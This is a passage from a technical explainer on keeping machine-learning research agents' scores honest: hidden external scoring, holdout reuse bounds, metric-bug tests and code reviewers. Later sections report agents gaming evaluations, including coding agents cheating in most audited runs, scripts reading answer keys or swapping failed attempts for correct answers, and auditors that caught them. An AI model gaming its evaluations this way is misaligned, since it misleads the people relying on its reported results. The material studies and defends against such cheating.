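Real hospital records show the same pattern. In a version of the MIMIC-IV database with 430,731 admissions, leaky variables raised AUPRC by 0.38 but AUC by only 0.07. An agent that maximises AUC would therefore get a modest, believable improvement in its score when it adopted an invalid model.

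## Does scoring candidates outside the agent's control solve the problem?

External scoring solves the part of the problem caused by the agent's own scoring code. If a separate program computes every score from labels the agent can't see, a silent bug in the agent's metric can no longer push a poor candidate to the top of the ranking. In the main experiment on this, removing external scoring from AIRA2 lowered its result after 24 hours by about 15 percentile points. External scoring doesn't prevent other faults, such as overfitting to a small validation set, bugs in the external program, and answers that the agent can find online.

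### Hidden Consistent Evaluation, step by step

Hambardzumyan and colleagues call their protocol Hidden Consistent Evaluation. It works like this:

1. Before the search begins, the researchers split the labelled data at random into a training set (80%), a search set (10%) and a selection set (10%). Every candidate in every repeated run uses the same split.
2. The agents receive the training set with its labels. The labels of the other two sets stay hidden from them.
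3. An agent takes one or two existing candidates and revises them in its own container. It can run experiments, read logs and test ideas on the training set before it submits a new candidate.
4. The orchestrator, the program that manages the search, runs the candidate in a separate container and scores its predictions on the search set.
5. The agent receives only that score, which also becomes the candidate's fitness.
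6. When time runs out, the orchestrator compares the candidates' scores on the selection set, which played no part in the search, and submits the best one.

With 10,000 labelled rows, the agents would train on 8,000, and the search and the final choice would each rest on 1,000.

A shared validation split makes comparisons much less noisy. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time, and on 5% of examples one is right and the other wrong. If each model is scored on a separately drawn set of 1,000 examples, the difference between their scores has a standard error of $\sqrt{2\times0.8\times0.2/1000}$, or 1.8 percentage points. If both are scored on the same 1,000 examples, only the examples where one is right and the other wrong contribute to the difference, and the standard error falls to $\sqrt{0.05/1000}$, or 0.7 points.

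Other systems hide the scoring in slightly different ways. *MELD* (2026) also scores every candidate outside the agents' workspace, and it restores the protected scoring files before each validation. In *EvoPolicyGym* (2026), agents write policies for simulated environments and learn from training cases they can inspect. Once the training budget runs out, a server scores all the valid saved versions on 16 hidden cases, picks the best and reports its result on 32 further cases. *Scientist World* (2026) lets agents run a visible evaluator as they work, then makes the finished method read-only before the hidden evaluator enters the workspace. *EvoPolicyGym* and *Scientist World* give the search no feedback from hidden data, so the search can't overfit to that data.

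### The chatbot script under the protocol

Suppose an agent under Hidden Consistent Evaluation writes the chatbot script again, with text labels in the data and 0, 1 and 2 in the call to `log_loss`. It splits the training set in its own container, fits a model and prints a log-loss of 0.0, as before. When it submits the candidate, the orchestrator runs the candidate on the search set, collects three probabilities for each comparison and computes the log-loss with its own code. For a typical model, the result might be 1.02. The candidate is ranked by that score, not by the 0.0 in the agent's log.

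A sound candidate with a score of 1.00 now ranks above this one. A child that repairs the faulty line no longer drops in the ranking, because the line has no effect on fitness. The next agent to work on the script also has a clue that the first one lacked, because if it reruns the code, it gets a score of 0.0 that doesn't match the external score of 1.02.

The protocol also exposes some errors in the prediction file that self-reported scores can miss. Under self-reporting, a script could correctly compute a good score but write its test predictions with the columns in the wrong order. External scoring uses the predictions themselves, so this mistake would produce a poor score during the search instead of only at the end.

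The bug can still do harm within a single step. Agents need to run quick tests of their own between submissions, and a faulty local metric returns 0.0 for every learning rate they try. A script that stops training when the validation loss stops improving would stop too early, because a loss of 0.0 can't improve. The agent would then submit an undertrained model. External scoring would correctly rate it as poor, so the damage would be limited to one weak candidate and some wasted compute.

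All of this follows from the protocol's rules and was not measured, because the experiment did not include the chatbot contest.

### What happened when the researchers removed the protocol

Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 on 30 MLE-bench competitions using eight GPUs for 72 hours, with three seeds per task. They then ran a version without the protocol, in which agents chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores, as AIDE does. Both versions used Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro.

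| Measure | Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile rank | With the protocol | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| | Without it | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| | Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |
| Medal rate (%) | With the protocol | 38.9 | 57.8 | 61.1 |
| | Without it | 29.7 | 46.5 | 47.5 |
| | Difference | 9.2 | 11.3 | 13.6 |
| Gold medal rate (%) | With the protocol | 20.0 | 32.2 | 36.7 |
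| | Without it | 12.9 | 30.7 | 32.7 |
| | Difference | 7.1 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

The percentile ranks have standard errors of 3.4 to 4.3 points. The three differences are about 2.7 to 3.6 standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them.

The paper's text gives gains of 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72, which are smaller than those in its table. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, but uneven averaging may be the cause. Three seeds on 30 tasks make 90 runs, but every medal rate in the table for the version without the protocol matches a whole number of runs out of 101. Extra runs on some tasks would give those tasks more weight than they would have in a task-by-task average. Both pairs of figures show a large benefit.

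The protocol affected gold medals much less than percentile rank. At 24 hours the gold rates differed by 1.5 points, well within the margin of error. So the protocol seems to have helped mostly by preventing poor submissions, and less by improving the best ones. We would expect this if false scores sometimes cause an agent to submit a bad candidate when it has a decent one.

Without the protocol, two more days of search on eight GPUs gained almost nothing, but didn't clearly make the result worse. Between 24 and 72 hours, the percentile rank in the table fell by 0.5 points and the medal rate rose by 1.0. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe performance as peaking early and then degrading, which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

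### Noise or overfitting?

Toledo and colleagues attributed the trouble in long runs partly to overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that the scores were unreliable from the start because of lucky splits and spurious successes.

The researchers first reproduced the stalled progress with self-reported scores. They then fixed the data split and moved scoring outside the agent's control. With these changes, average test performance rose throughout the three-day search, even though the search kept choosing candidates by their scores on the same hidden examples (the search set). Picking candidates by their scores on an unseen selection set instead made only a marginal difference. If repeated use of the search set had caused overfitting, candidates picked on it should have done worse on the test set over time and fallen behind those picked on the selection set.

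The results for individual tasks are consistent with this. Between 24 and 72 hours, AIRA2's mean percentile rank rose on 24 of the 30 tasks and stayed at 100 on four. It fell by 2.2 points on a tweet analysis task and by 1.8 on taxi fares, but with three runs per task, such drops could easily be due to chance. The gap between the submitted candidate and the best one by test score was about 4 points at 24 hours and slightly smaller at 72. If overfitting had been growing, the gap should have widened.

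After three hours, the version without the protocol was already 16.5 points behind, even though it had not yet made most of its choices. Adaptive overfitting builds up as the search makes more choices, so something other than long reuse of the validation data must explain most of that gap.

This is good evidence that AIRA2 overfits little under the protocol. It says less about what went wrong in earlier agents, because the experiment changed several things at once:

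| | Without the protocol | With the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Validation examples | Each candidate's own split | One split for all candidates |
| Metric code | The agent's own | The orchestrator's |
| Validation labels | Visible to the agent | Hidden |
| Data for the final choice | The scores that guided the search | A separate set |

The separate selection set probably contributed little, because choosing on it instead of the search set made only a marginal difference. The other three changes could each account for much of the gain. Hiding the labels is especially relevant to this dispute, because an agent that can see its validation labels can overfit by training on them, by accident or on purpose. Bertran and colleagues produced severe overfitting this way, although they had pushed their agents to do it.

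"Noise" is also an imprecise word for what the protocol removes, which includes both lucky splits, which are random, and the text-label bug, which returns 0.0 every time. Hambardzumyan and colleagues treat both as an unreliable signal and never count how many candidates had a metric bug, so their experiment can't show how many of the 15 points were lost to such bugs.

Two more versions of AIRA2 would help to separate the causes. In one, agents would all use the fixed split but compute their own scores. In the other, the orchestrator would compute the scores but draw a new split for each candidate. If the first version did nearly as well as the full protocol, inconsistent splits would be the main cause. If the second did, the main cause would be the agents' control over labels and scoring code.

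The paper's abstract attributes the earlier "overfitting" to evaluation noise without qualification, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. In the body, Hambardzumyan and colleagues write that the results "strongly" suggest this, and they allow that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more compute.

### A fixed score that stopped meaning anything

True overfitting has already occurred in a search with a fixed score. In the *cua-speedrun* experiment described earlier, a coding agent drove its validation error almost to zero, but the error on a model outside the search did not improve.

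Inconsistent scoring can't explain this, because *cua-speedrun* tested every method on the same six models in the same way and gave the agent only the resulting error. The case therefore contradicts the AIRA2 paper's claim that once the metric is fixed "the agent improves reliably". A fixed metric removes one source of false progress, but using only six validation cases left another.

The experiment was only partly equivalent to Hidden Consistent Evaluation, because the agent could study the six models' results, whereas AIRA2's agents never get the labels of the search set. The held-out error also comes from a single model, so its slight rise shows only that the method did not improve. Still, the near-perfect validation error would have misled anyone who relied on it, even though there was no bug.

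The two results are compatible if the amount of validation data determines which fault does more damage. Kaggle tasks often provide hundreds or thousands of validation examples, so inconsistent scoring can do more damage than adaptive overfitting, whereas with six cases adaptive overfitting does more.

### How often can a search reuse the same examples?

Statistical theory offers some help in deciding how many examples are enough. Suppose someone fixes $k$ candidates before looking at the validation data, and scores each on the same $n$ independent examples with a measure between 0 and 1, such as accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that any one score is far from the truth. Adding up that chance over all the candidates gives

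$$\Pr(\text{some score is off by more than }\varepsilon)\le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a margin that holds for every candidate at once, with 95% confidence:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}$$

| Validation examples | 1 candidate | 500 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 146 | 11.2 points | 18.4 points | 24.5 points |
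| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 7.0 points | 9.4 points |
| 5,000 | 1.9 points | 3.1 points | 4.2 points |
| 50,000 | 0.6 points | 1.0 points | 1.3 points |

The first row uses the validation set size from *MELD*'s house-price task. With six examples, as in *cua-speedrun*, the margin for 34 candidates would be 78 points, which is too wide to be a useful guarantee.

More examples narrow the margin a great deal, while going from 500 candidates to a million widens it by only about a third. But the formula doesn't apply to a search, because it requires candidates that don't depend on the validation data, and in a search each new candidate depends on the scores of earlier ones. If it did apply, reusing the validation data would hardly matter.

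*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how much that matters with an attack on a competition leaderboard. The attacker submits random guesses for a set of hidden yes-or-no labels, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. A guess that scored 51% agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than not. The vote adds up these small agreements, while the errors mostly cancel out.

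With 4,000 labels and 500 random guesses, the vote's leaderboard accuracy is about 58% by a normal approximation. Its true accuracy is 50%, because the guesses contain no information about the task. The formula for 500 fixed candidates gives an error of at most 3.5 points. The error from this attack grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, so quadrupling the number of submissions doubles it.

Ordinary data analysis can go wrong in a similar way without any attacker. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which an analyst had 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 features. The features and labels were random, so no model could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept features that correlated with the label by at least $1/\sqrt{n}$, in the same direction, in both sets, and combined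 500 of them into a simple classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%.

A short calculation reproduces that figure. Chance correlations in the holdout set are typically about $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 0.01, in size, and those that pass the cutoff average about 0.015. Combining 500 such features shifts the classifier's output towards the right answer by $\sqrt{500}\times0.015$, or about 0.34 standard deviations. A normal variable with that shift has the right sign 63% of the time. The analyst checked each feature against the holdout set, as many textbooks would recommend, but doing so made the set unreliable for measuring the final model.

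### Releasing less information

A search can reuse validation data for longer if each answer reveals less about that data. Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, a method through which the analyst queries the holdout set. It compares a model's accuracy on the training and holdout sets. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04 with a little random noise added, it returns the training accuracy, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout examples. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout accuracy with some noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

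The number of questions can then grow exponentially with the number of holdout examples, as long as the number of budget deductions grows more slowly than the square of the number of examples. On the random data, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, and its reported accuracy was within about 0.04 of the true accuracy. The experiment used less noise than the proof requires, so the formal guarantee did not cover it.

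Thresholdout would need some changes to suit machine learning agents. Flexible models often score far better on their training data than on new data, so almost every bug-free candidate would use up some of the budget. The proof still holds with any other estimate in place of the training accuracy, so Thresholdout could in principle use the agent's own cross-validation accuracy. A sound estimate would usually pass, and an estimate of 100% from a broken script would trigger a correction.

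The method of Blum and Hardt, the Ladder, is simpler. It keeps the best score so far and releases a new one only if a submission beats it by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. It also rounds each score it releases, so small fluctuations reveal nothing. Whatever strategy the competitors use, the error of the best score on the leaderboard is at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

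The Ladder's error bound depends on the number of submissions $k$ only through a logarithm, whereas the error of an ordinary leaderboard under attack can grow with the square root of $k$. The margin is hard to choose in practice, so a second version of the Ladder sets it automatically from how much two submissions differ on the same examples.

Real competitors may not need such protection. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, whose public leaderboard was based on 3,600 examples. There had been little overfitting, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's method. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use a leaderboard only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are already following the Ladder's rule in effect.

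Bertran and colleagues adapted the idea for AI agents by returning a single bit, which says whether a new model beat the best so far. This makes it possible to count everything the agent could have learned. The first model always counts as an improvement, so with a limit of $T$ models, the number of possible histories up to the $j$-th improvement is

$$N_j=\binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

This count can replace $k$ in Hoeffding's bound because each history leads to one model and the histories can be listed without looking at the validation data. With 50 models and seven improvements, there are about 14 million histories. For 5,000 validation examples, the margin is then 4.7 points, including an allowance for checking all seven improvements. A tighter version of the bound for classification tasks gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the actual gaps between validation and holdout accuracy were 0.0 to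 1.9 points.

The guarantee weakens as the search gets longer. With 500 models and 20 improvements, the same calculation gives a margin of about 9 points, far more than the difference between most good candidates. This is a worst-case bound, and the errors agents produce in practice seem to be much smaller.

One explanation for this, from Bertran and colleagues, is that good strategies can be described in very few words, so there are fewer of them to choose between and fewer chances for one to score well by coincidence. They had a language model compress each successful strategy into at most 32 tokens (short pieces of text) and gave the result to a fresh agent with no access to the validation data or the original code. On 38 of 41 improvements, the fresh agent matched the original validation performance to within 5%. When the original agents had trained on the validation examples, fresh agents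 could not reproduce the gains.

Hidden Consistent Evaluation returns a numerical score for every candidate, so neither the Ladder's guarantee nor the one-bit bound applies to its search set. The simple formula does apply to its selection set, because the search never uses those examples and the candidates are therefore chosen independently of them. With 500 candidates and 5,000 selection examples, every selection score would be within 3.1 points of the truth with 95% confidence, however badly the search had overfitted. Shortlisting ten candidates by search score first would cut the margin to 2.4 points. This guarantee is the best argument for keeping the selection set, even though the set made little difference in the AIRA2 experiment.

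### What the protocol costs

Hidden Consistent Evaluation withholds 20% of the labelled data from training. AIRA2 submits its chosen candidate without retraining it on the full data, so its models learn from fewer examples than those of rival agents, which can train on all the labelled data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues rightly call the comparison conservative for this reason. They don't separately measure how much this reduces performance, but the loss is likely to be largest where labelled data are scarce, which is also where a 10% search set is least reliable. Retraining the chosen candidate on all the data would recover some of the loss but leave no hidden examples for checking the retrained model.

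The protocol also requires people to reformat each task, create the extra splits and set up the external scoring before the agents start. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe this as a one-time job and expect future agents to do it. Giving agents this job would bring back the original weakness in a more serious form, because a mistake in their splitting or scoring code would affect every candidate in the search.

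Even a careful person can choose the wrong split. AIRA2 splits data at random, which causes leakage if the rows are ordered in time or if scans of the same patient end up on both sides of the split. All candidates would then be scored on the same flawed split, and the search would steadily favour those that benefit most from the leakage.

### What remains exposed

External scoring relies on one program to compute scores correctly, instead of hundreds of agent-written scripts. This is usually better, since people can test one program thoroughly, but a bug in it could affect every candidate's score. Some bugs would be obvious, such as the text-label mismatch in the orchestrator's log-loss code, which would give every candidate a score of 0.0. Others would do little harm, because an error that shifts all scores equally leaves the ranking unchanged.

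The dangerous bugs are those that only some candidates trigger. Suppose the external scoring program skips rows with missing predictions. A candidate that crashes on difficult examples and leaves them blank would then be scored only on the easy ones and could outscore better models.

Evaluation software contains faults of this kind. *cua-speedrun* tested how widely used tools pass an agent's keyboard and mouse actions to a test computer. Of 94 types of input, 11 failed. For example, a request to type "<" produced ">", and accented letters disappeared. In the software around one agent, a command to scroll down moved the page up. An agent could therefore choose the right action and still fail the task. After repairs, all 94 types worked in each of five tests.

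Hiding the labels also doesn't help if the answers are available elsewhere, as with AIRA2's FinQA lookup table. *MELD* prevents this for image and language tasks by running candidates without network access.

Scoring candidates outside the agent's control can't remove what a language model memorised during training. Many winning Kaggle solutions are public, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues note that a longer search may give the model more chances to recall one. Some of AIRA2's steady improvement over 72 hours could come from such recall. But recall can't easily explain the gap between the versions with and without the protocol, because both used the same language model and ran for the same amount of time.

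## Can a false score be detected before the search builds on it?

If candidates still compute their own scores, the search can test each score before ranking the candidate. Tests that take less than a second would catch the false 0.0 on the chatbot task. They don't reliably detect data leakage, because a script can train on information it shouldn't have and still compute its score correctly. Finding a leak requires reviewing the code and the data, which is slower and more error-prone.

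### Plausibility limits

A plausibility limit determines which scores the search accepts without further checks. On the chatbot task, where gold required 0.984, a designer might set the limit at 0.9, and the false score of 0.0 falls far below it. An average error of ten cents on a house-price task would also fail such a test by a wide margin.

To set the limit, the designer needs to know roughly what a good score is, from a leaderboard or earlier work, and a new problem may have neither. The limit also misses errors that produce plausible scores. If the search sets aside every log-loss below 0.9, a buggy solution that scores 0.91 still ranks first. The partial label mismatch described earlier, which gives an untrained model 0.984, would pass. So would many of the leaks that Roth planted, since most raised AUC by less than 0.05 on average.

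A tight limit also rejects real advances. AIRA2's four clean results on small molecules improved on the published ones by 8% to 29%, so a limit set at the best published score would have rejected all four. A score beyond the limit should therefore trigger an inspection rather than an automatic rejection.

### Scoring predictions with a known answer

Another test examines only the scoring code. The system calls the candidate's metric function with the real validation labels and made-up predictions whose correct score is known in advance. With three classes, predicting 1/3 for each class must give a log-loss of $\ln 3$, about 1.099, whatever the labels are. *AIRA2* shows that the faulty call in the chatbot script gives 0.0 for any set of predictions, so the script would return 0.0 here too.

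The same test also detects and measures a partial mismatch. A result of 0.984 instead of 1.099 would mean that the function ignored about one label in ten.

Random predictions also work, with some noise. If a program draws the three probabilities uniformly from all combinations that add up to 1, the expected log-loss is 1.5, with a standard error of about 0.035 on 1,000 examples. For AUC, random predictions should give 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.018 with 500 examples of each class.

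Perfect predictions can reveal columns in the wrong order, which equal probabilities can't because every column holds the same number. The system puts a probability of 1 on each true answer, in the script's own column order, and checks that the loss is almost 0. If the metric reads every column as a different class, the loss is about 36. The text-label bug returns 0 on this test too and so passes it, which is why the system also needs the equal-probability test.

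To run either test, the system must be able to call the scoring code separately from the training code. AIDE's candidates are single scripts with no fixed structure, so a designer would have to change the prompt to require a metric function with a standard name.

### Shuffling predictions against labels

The shuffle test keeps the candidate's real predictions but pairs each one with the label of a randomly chosen row. If the score is sound, shuffling should make it worse. The chatbot script would print 0.0 both before and after the shuffle.

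For log-loss, the test has an exact pass mark. Let $q_k$ be the share of validation labels in class $k$. Averaged over all possible shuffles, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_k q_k\left(-\ln P_{ik}\right)\;\ge\;-\sum_k q_k\ln q_k$$

The right-hand side is the score of the best constant prediction, about 1.1 on the chatbot task. If the average shuffled score is clearly below that, the metric code is faulty, even if shuffling made the score worse.

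A wrong column order shows up in the opposite way. In the earlier example, scrambled columns gave a good model a loss of 2.303. With classes of equal size, shuffling the labels lowers this loss to about 1.61. If a model scores better against shuffled labels than against the real ones, the scoring is almost certainly faulty.

The shuffle test does not detect leakage. A model with leakage does predict the validation labels, so shuffling lowers its score just as it would for a model without leakage.

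A version that takes more compute shuffles the labels before rerunning the whole script, including training. The earlier script that selected features using all the rows reached an accuracy of 0.76 on random data. It would again score well above 0.5 with shuffled labels, while a sound script would score about 0.5. This version can find leaks in the procedure but not in the variables. For example, shuffling removes the link between a hospital patient's length of stay and death, so a model that uses length of stay drops to chance and passes.

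### Recomputing the score from saved predictions

The system can also recompute the metric with separate code. For log-loss, a few lines of code can look up the probability of each true answer and average the negative logarithms. The code should stop with an error if a label has no matching column. On the chatbot script, it would either stop or return something like 1.02, and both outcomes contradict the printed 0.0.

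Code that recomputes the score inside the candidate's script checks only the metric. It is better for each candidate to save its validation predictions with their row numbers, and for a separate program to read the true labels from the original data file, recompute the score and compare it with the one the search recorded. This can also catch predictions in the wrong row order, or a language model that copied the best fold's score instead of the average. Unlike with full external scoring, the agent still has the labels and controls the data split.

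The candidate's reported score and the program's recomputed score come from the same predictions, so they should agree to within rounding. Chance can't explain a larger difference, and false alarms should be rare. One can occur if the program and the candidate combine folds differently, because the mean of five folds' AUCs usually differs from the AUC of all the predictions together. The program therefore has to combine them the same way the candidate does.

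Rerunning code from scratch gives less clear-cut results. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) applied an automated workflow to 4,452 published sets of data and code. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. A check that flags 78% of its material needs a way to separate trivial differences from serious ones.

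A person should write and test the separate metric code, because a language model asked to check the chatbot script might well make the same `log_loss` call in the same old version of scikit-learn.

| Fault | Plausibility limit | Equal probabilities | Shuffled labels | Recomputed from saved predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text labels, log-loss of 0.0 | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| One label in ten unmatched | Missed | Caught | Sometimes caught | Caught |
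| Columns in the wrong order | Caught only if the limit covers bad scores | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Wrong number read from the log | Sometimes caught | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Lucky split | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Data leakage | Caught only if extreme | Missed | Missed | Missed |

### Checking the code for leaks

*MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for Kaggle-style tasks with a built-in leakage checker. Before any candidate runs, the system extracts the block of code that prepares the data, and a language model checks it for leaks. If the model finds one, it writes a corrected block, and the system puts that back into the script.

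Nam and colleagues also ran the agent without the checker on the Spaceship Titanic competition. The agent's revisions raised validation accuracy from 0.8188 to 0.8677, while test accuracy fell from 0.8033 to 0.7343. The language model had built input features from the answer column, which the test data does not contain. An accuracy of 0.87 is not obviously wrong, and recomputing it would have given the same number.

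One competition is not enough to estimate how often the checker finds a leak or alters sound code. The paper's other example is a script that filled in missing values with medians from the training and test rows combined. Roth found that this type of leak raises AUC by less than 0.005 on average, so a checker could correct many such cases with little effect on the search. The checker examines only the data preparation, so it would miss a faulty call to `log_loss` later in the script.

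Ordinary software can detect some leaks. *LeakageDetector* (2025) is a plugin for the PyCharm code editor that finds leaks and helps the programmer correct them. It covers only some causes of leakage, and its developers planned to add more.

### Tracing where the data came from

A leak can also enter through a data file, even when the code that loads it looks normal. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a review method for such cases. It divides an agent's code and execution records into small units, each linked to its source, and connects related units in a graph. A language model reads the relevant parts and judges whether the agent made a choice that the user should check.

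Sun and colleagues attached this method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex reviews its own results after it has carried out a plan, or after 10 tool calls or five minutes of work. It must inspect the code, the origin of the data and the execution records before it gives a verdict.

In one test case, Codex compared a baseline classifier with three alternatives on 120 validation examples. The baseline got 86 right. The best alternative, trained on 80 samples in addition to the original 200, got 90. Without the review, Codex delivered that version and reported a gain of 3.33 percentage points. With the review, Codex traced the extra samples, found that 8 of the 80 were altered copies of validation records, disclosed the leak and kept the baseline.

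This candidate would have passed the quick tests, because 75% is a believable accuracy and the script computed it correctly. Luck could also explain the gain, since a score on 120 examples has a standard error of about 4 points. Retraining with the other 72 samples would have shown how much of the gain came from the leak.

Sun and colleagues ran five cases of this kind, each once with the review and once without. With the review, Codex found and disclosed the main problem in every case. They adapted all five cases from documented failures, so the results don't measure false alarms on sound work.

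### Auditing agents and reviewers that only read

In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang et al., 2026), coding agents built other agents, and an auditing agent looked for cheating. The auditor, based on Claude Opus 4.6, can read every file from a run and execute commands. Its checklist of eight kinds of cheating includes scores too good for code that simple, so it would probably flag a perfect log-loss of 0.0.

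Lu and colleagues needed runs with cheating to test the auditor, but direct instructions to cheat almost always led to refusals. They instead withheld the API key for the language model that the finished agent was supposed to call, which made an honest solution very hard. Seven of eight runs broke the rules, and the auditor agreed with a human annotator on all eight.

The auditor agreed with the human on all eight runs, but so small a sample is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 63% (the lower end of the 95% confidence interval). Only one of the runs was clean, so an auditor that always answered "cheating" would have matched the human on seven. The auditor also works after a run has ended, so it can protect the reported result but can't stop the search from building on a false score.

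In other tests, the reviewer sees only a written report. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, Varga (2026) gave six language models a 2021 paper on recognising gestures from a drone. The paper reported 99% accuracy from recordings of six people, with 90% of the data used for training and 10% for testing. All six models concluded that the same people probably appeared in both parts, citing the nearly identical training and test curves and the almost complete absence of errors.

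The test covered only one paper, and the prompt asked directly whether it was free from leakage. Without a sound paper for comparison, it's unclear whether the models showed good judgement or habitually answer such questions with suspicion. Some models also listed lesser complaints, such as the lack of cross-validation, and a search would need a way to determine which complaints justify a lower rank.

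### Reviewers that run code

*A Society of AI Scientists* (Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, November 2026) describes a much larger test, in which 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote and reviewed studies for twelve weeks. Most of the experiments trained or probed small language models. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports the findings about the review process.

Referees that read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. They raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. Their objections were therefore almost no evidence that a draft was broken.

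Reading the code worked better. When the referees were offline, an agent serving as journal editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found within 15 minutes that none of it matched the submission's claims. One program looked up the answer key, one prompt contained the functions that the model was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. The editor's warning also led another agent to withdraw its own study because benchmark answers had leaked into it. The study's accuracy was 91.7% with the leak and 64.6% without it, and the lower figure was not statistically significant.

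A guest editor settled disputes that reading could not by turning 276 referee criticisms into scripts and running them on the submitted data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor. At this rate, if a search demoted every candidate that drew a major criticism, about half the demotions would be unjustified, and the search would still miss some serious faults that referees had called minor.

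In the study, agents recomputed main findings from saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. A script that replaces failures with correct answers could still pass such an audit, because the saved file would already contain the replacements.

### False alarms

A reviewer's false-alarm rate matters as much as its detection rate. Sun and colleagues measured both on 50 software projects with hidden changes and 50 without. The changes altered the programs' behavior but passed all existing tests, much as a silent metric bug does. With the evidence graph, the model GLM-5.3 flagged 76% of the changed projects and 12% of the unchanged ones. Kimi K3 flagged 88% and 22%, and GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 86% and 58%.

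If a share $\pi$ of candidates have a fault, the reviewer flags a fraction $t$ of those and a fraction $f$ of the rest, the chance that a flagged candidate really has a fault is

$$\Pr(\text{fault}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

The table applies this formula to the measured rates. The shares of faulty candidates are assumptions.

| Reviewer | 1% faulty | 10% faulty | 30% faulty |
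|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 6% | 41% | 73% |
| Kimi K3 | 4% | 31% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1% | 14% | 39% |

If 1% of all candidates have a fault, 94% of GLM-5.3's flags would be wrong. Faults are probably much more common among candidates that have just taken the lead, because selection favours inflated scores. A reviewer too unreliable to screen every candidate can therefore still be useful for checking new leaders.

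False alarms also take up people's time. In November 2026, a widely shared post announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that experts quickly recognised many of these as the AI's own errors. The first supposed error on the list was a claim that simulations match observations, which the astrophysicist Paul Torrey called perhaps generous but supported by evidence. Torrey looked at only a few items, from papers he already knew, so his comments don't give an error rate for the whole list.

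Detection is improving fast. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested automated checkers on papers that evaluate public policies, using test cases with one error each. The share of errors found rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months. The 99% doesn't account for false alarms, which the researchers measured with a different model.

To reduce false alarms, the search could require the reviewer to supply a short program that demonstrates the fault before a candidate is demoted. Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WitnessGym*, tested how well coding agents can write such programs for bugs planted in Java projects. Even when told the type and location of each bug, the best agent succeeded in only 68.9% of cases, so a strict rule would let many real bugs through. Metric bugs are probably easier to demonstrate, since a single call with equal probabilities exposes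 the one in the chatbot script.

### Shared blind spots

Code review can miss a bug when the reviewer shares the author's misconception. In the chatbot script, a comment gave the result of `idxmax` as "0, 1, 2", but the result was text labels. A reviewer who also expected numbers would agree with the comment and approve the code. Printing the result would reveal the labels immediately.

Maier reports that many agents in the 936-agent study used the same model families and shared blind spots. In a protein design competition, a team led by Yue Shen gave one agent the separate role of reviewer. Torres (2026) writes in *No. 036* that the reviewer helped but did not guarantee correctness, because the agents shared assumptions.

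Giving reviewers more evidence doesn't necessarily help. In roughly 70% to 80% of the cases where the reviewers tested by Sun and colleagues failed to locate a hidden change, they had the relevant code in front of them. But Codex found the copied validation records while reviewing its own work, so a second review with specific questions can succeed even when the same model does it.

### An order of checks

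These compute requirements and error rates suggest running the exact tests that need little compute on every candidate, and saving the fallible ones that need more for the candidates that influence the search most.

1. Before the run, a person writes the separate metric code and tests it with equal probabilities, perfect predictions and shuffled labels.
2. Every candidate saves its validation predictions, and the separate code recomputes the score. If the two scores disagree, the search marks the candidate as failed and passes both numbers to the Debug operator.
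3. If a score lies beyond the plausibility limit, the search holds the candidate back until a reviewer has examined it.
4. Before a new leader can become a parent, a reviewer reads its whole script and traces the origin of its training rows and input variables. It turns each suspicion into something the system can run, such as retraining without the doubtful variable.
5. Before submission, a model from another family or a person reviews the final candidate again.

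If a script does not save its predictions, the system can fall back on the equal-probability and shuffle tests.

Reviewing only the candidates that take the lead keeps the number of reviews small. If 500 scores arrived in random order, about seven would take the lead on average. A search that makes steady progress has more leaders than that, but still far fewer than 500. Evolutionary agents also build on candidates just below the top. In a population of ten, AIRA2's rule takes 87% of parents from the best three, so the review should cover any candidate that enters the top three.

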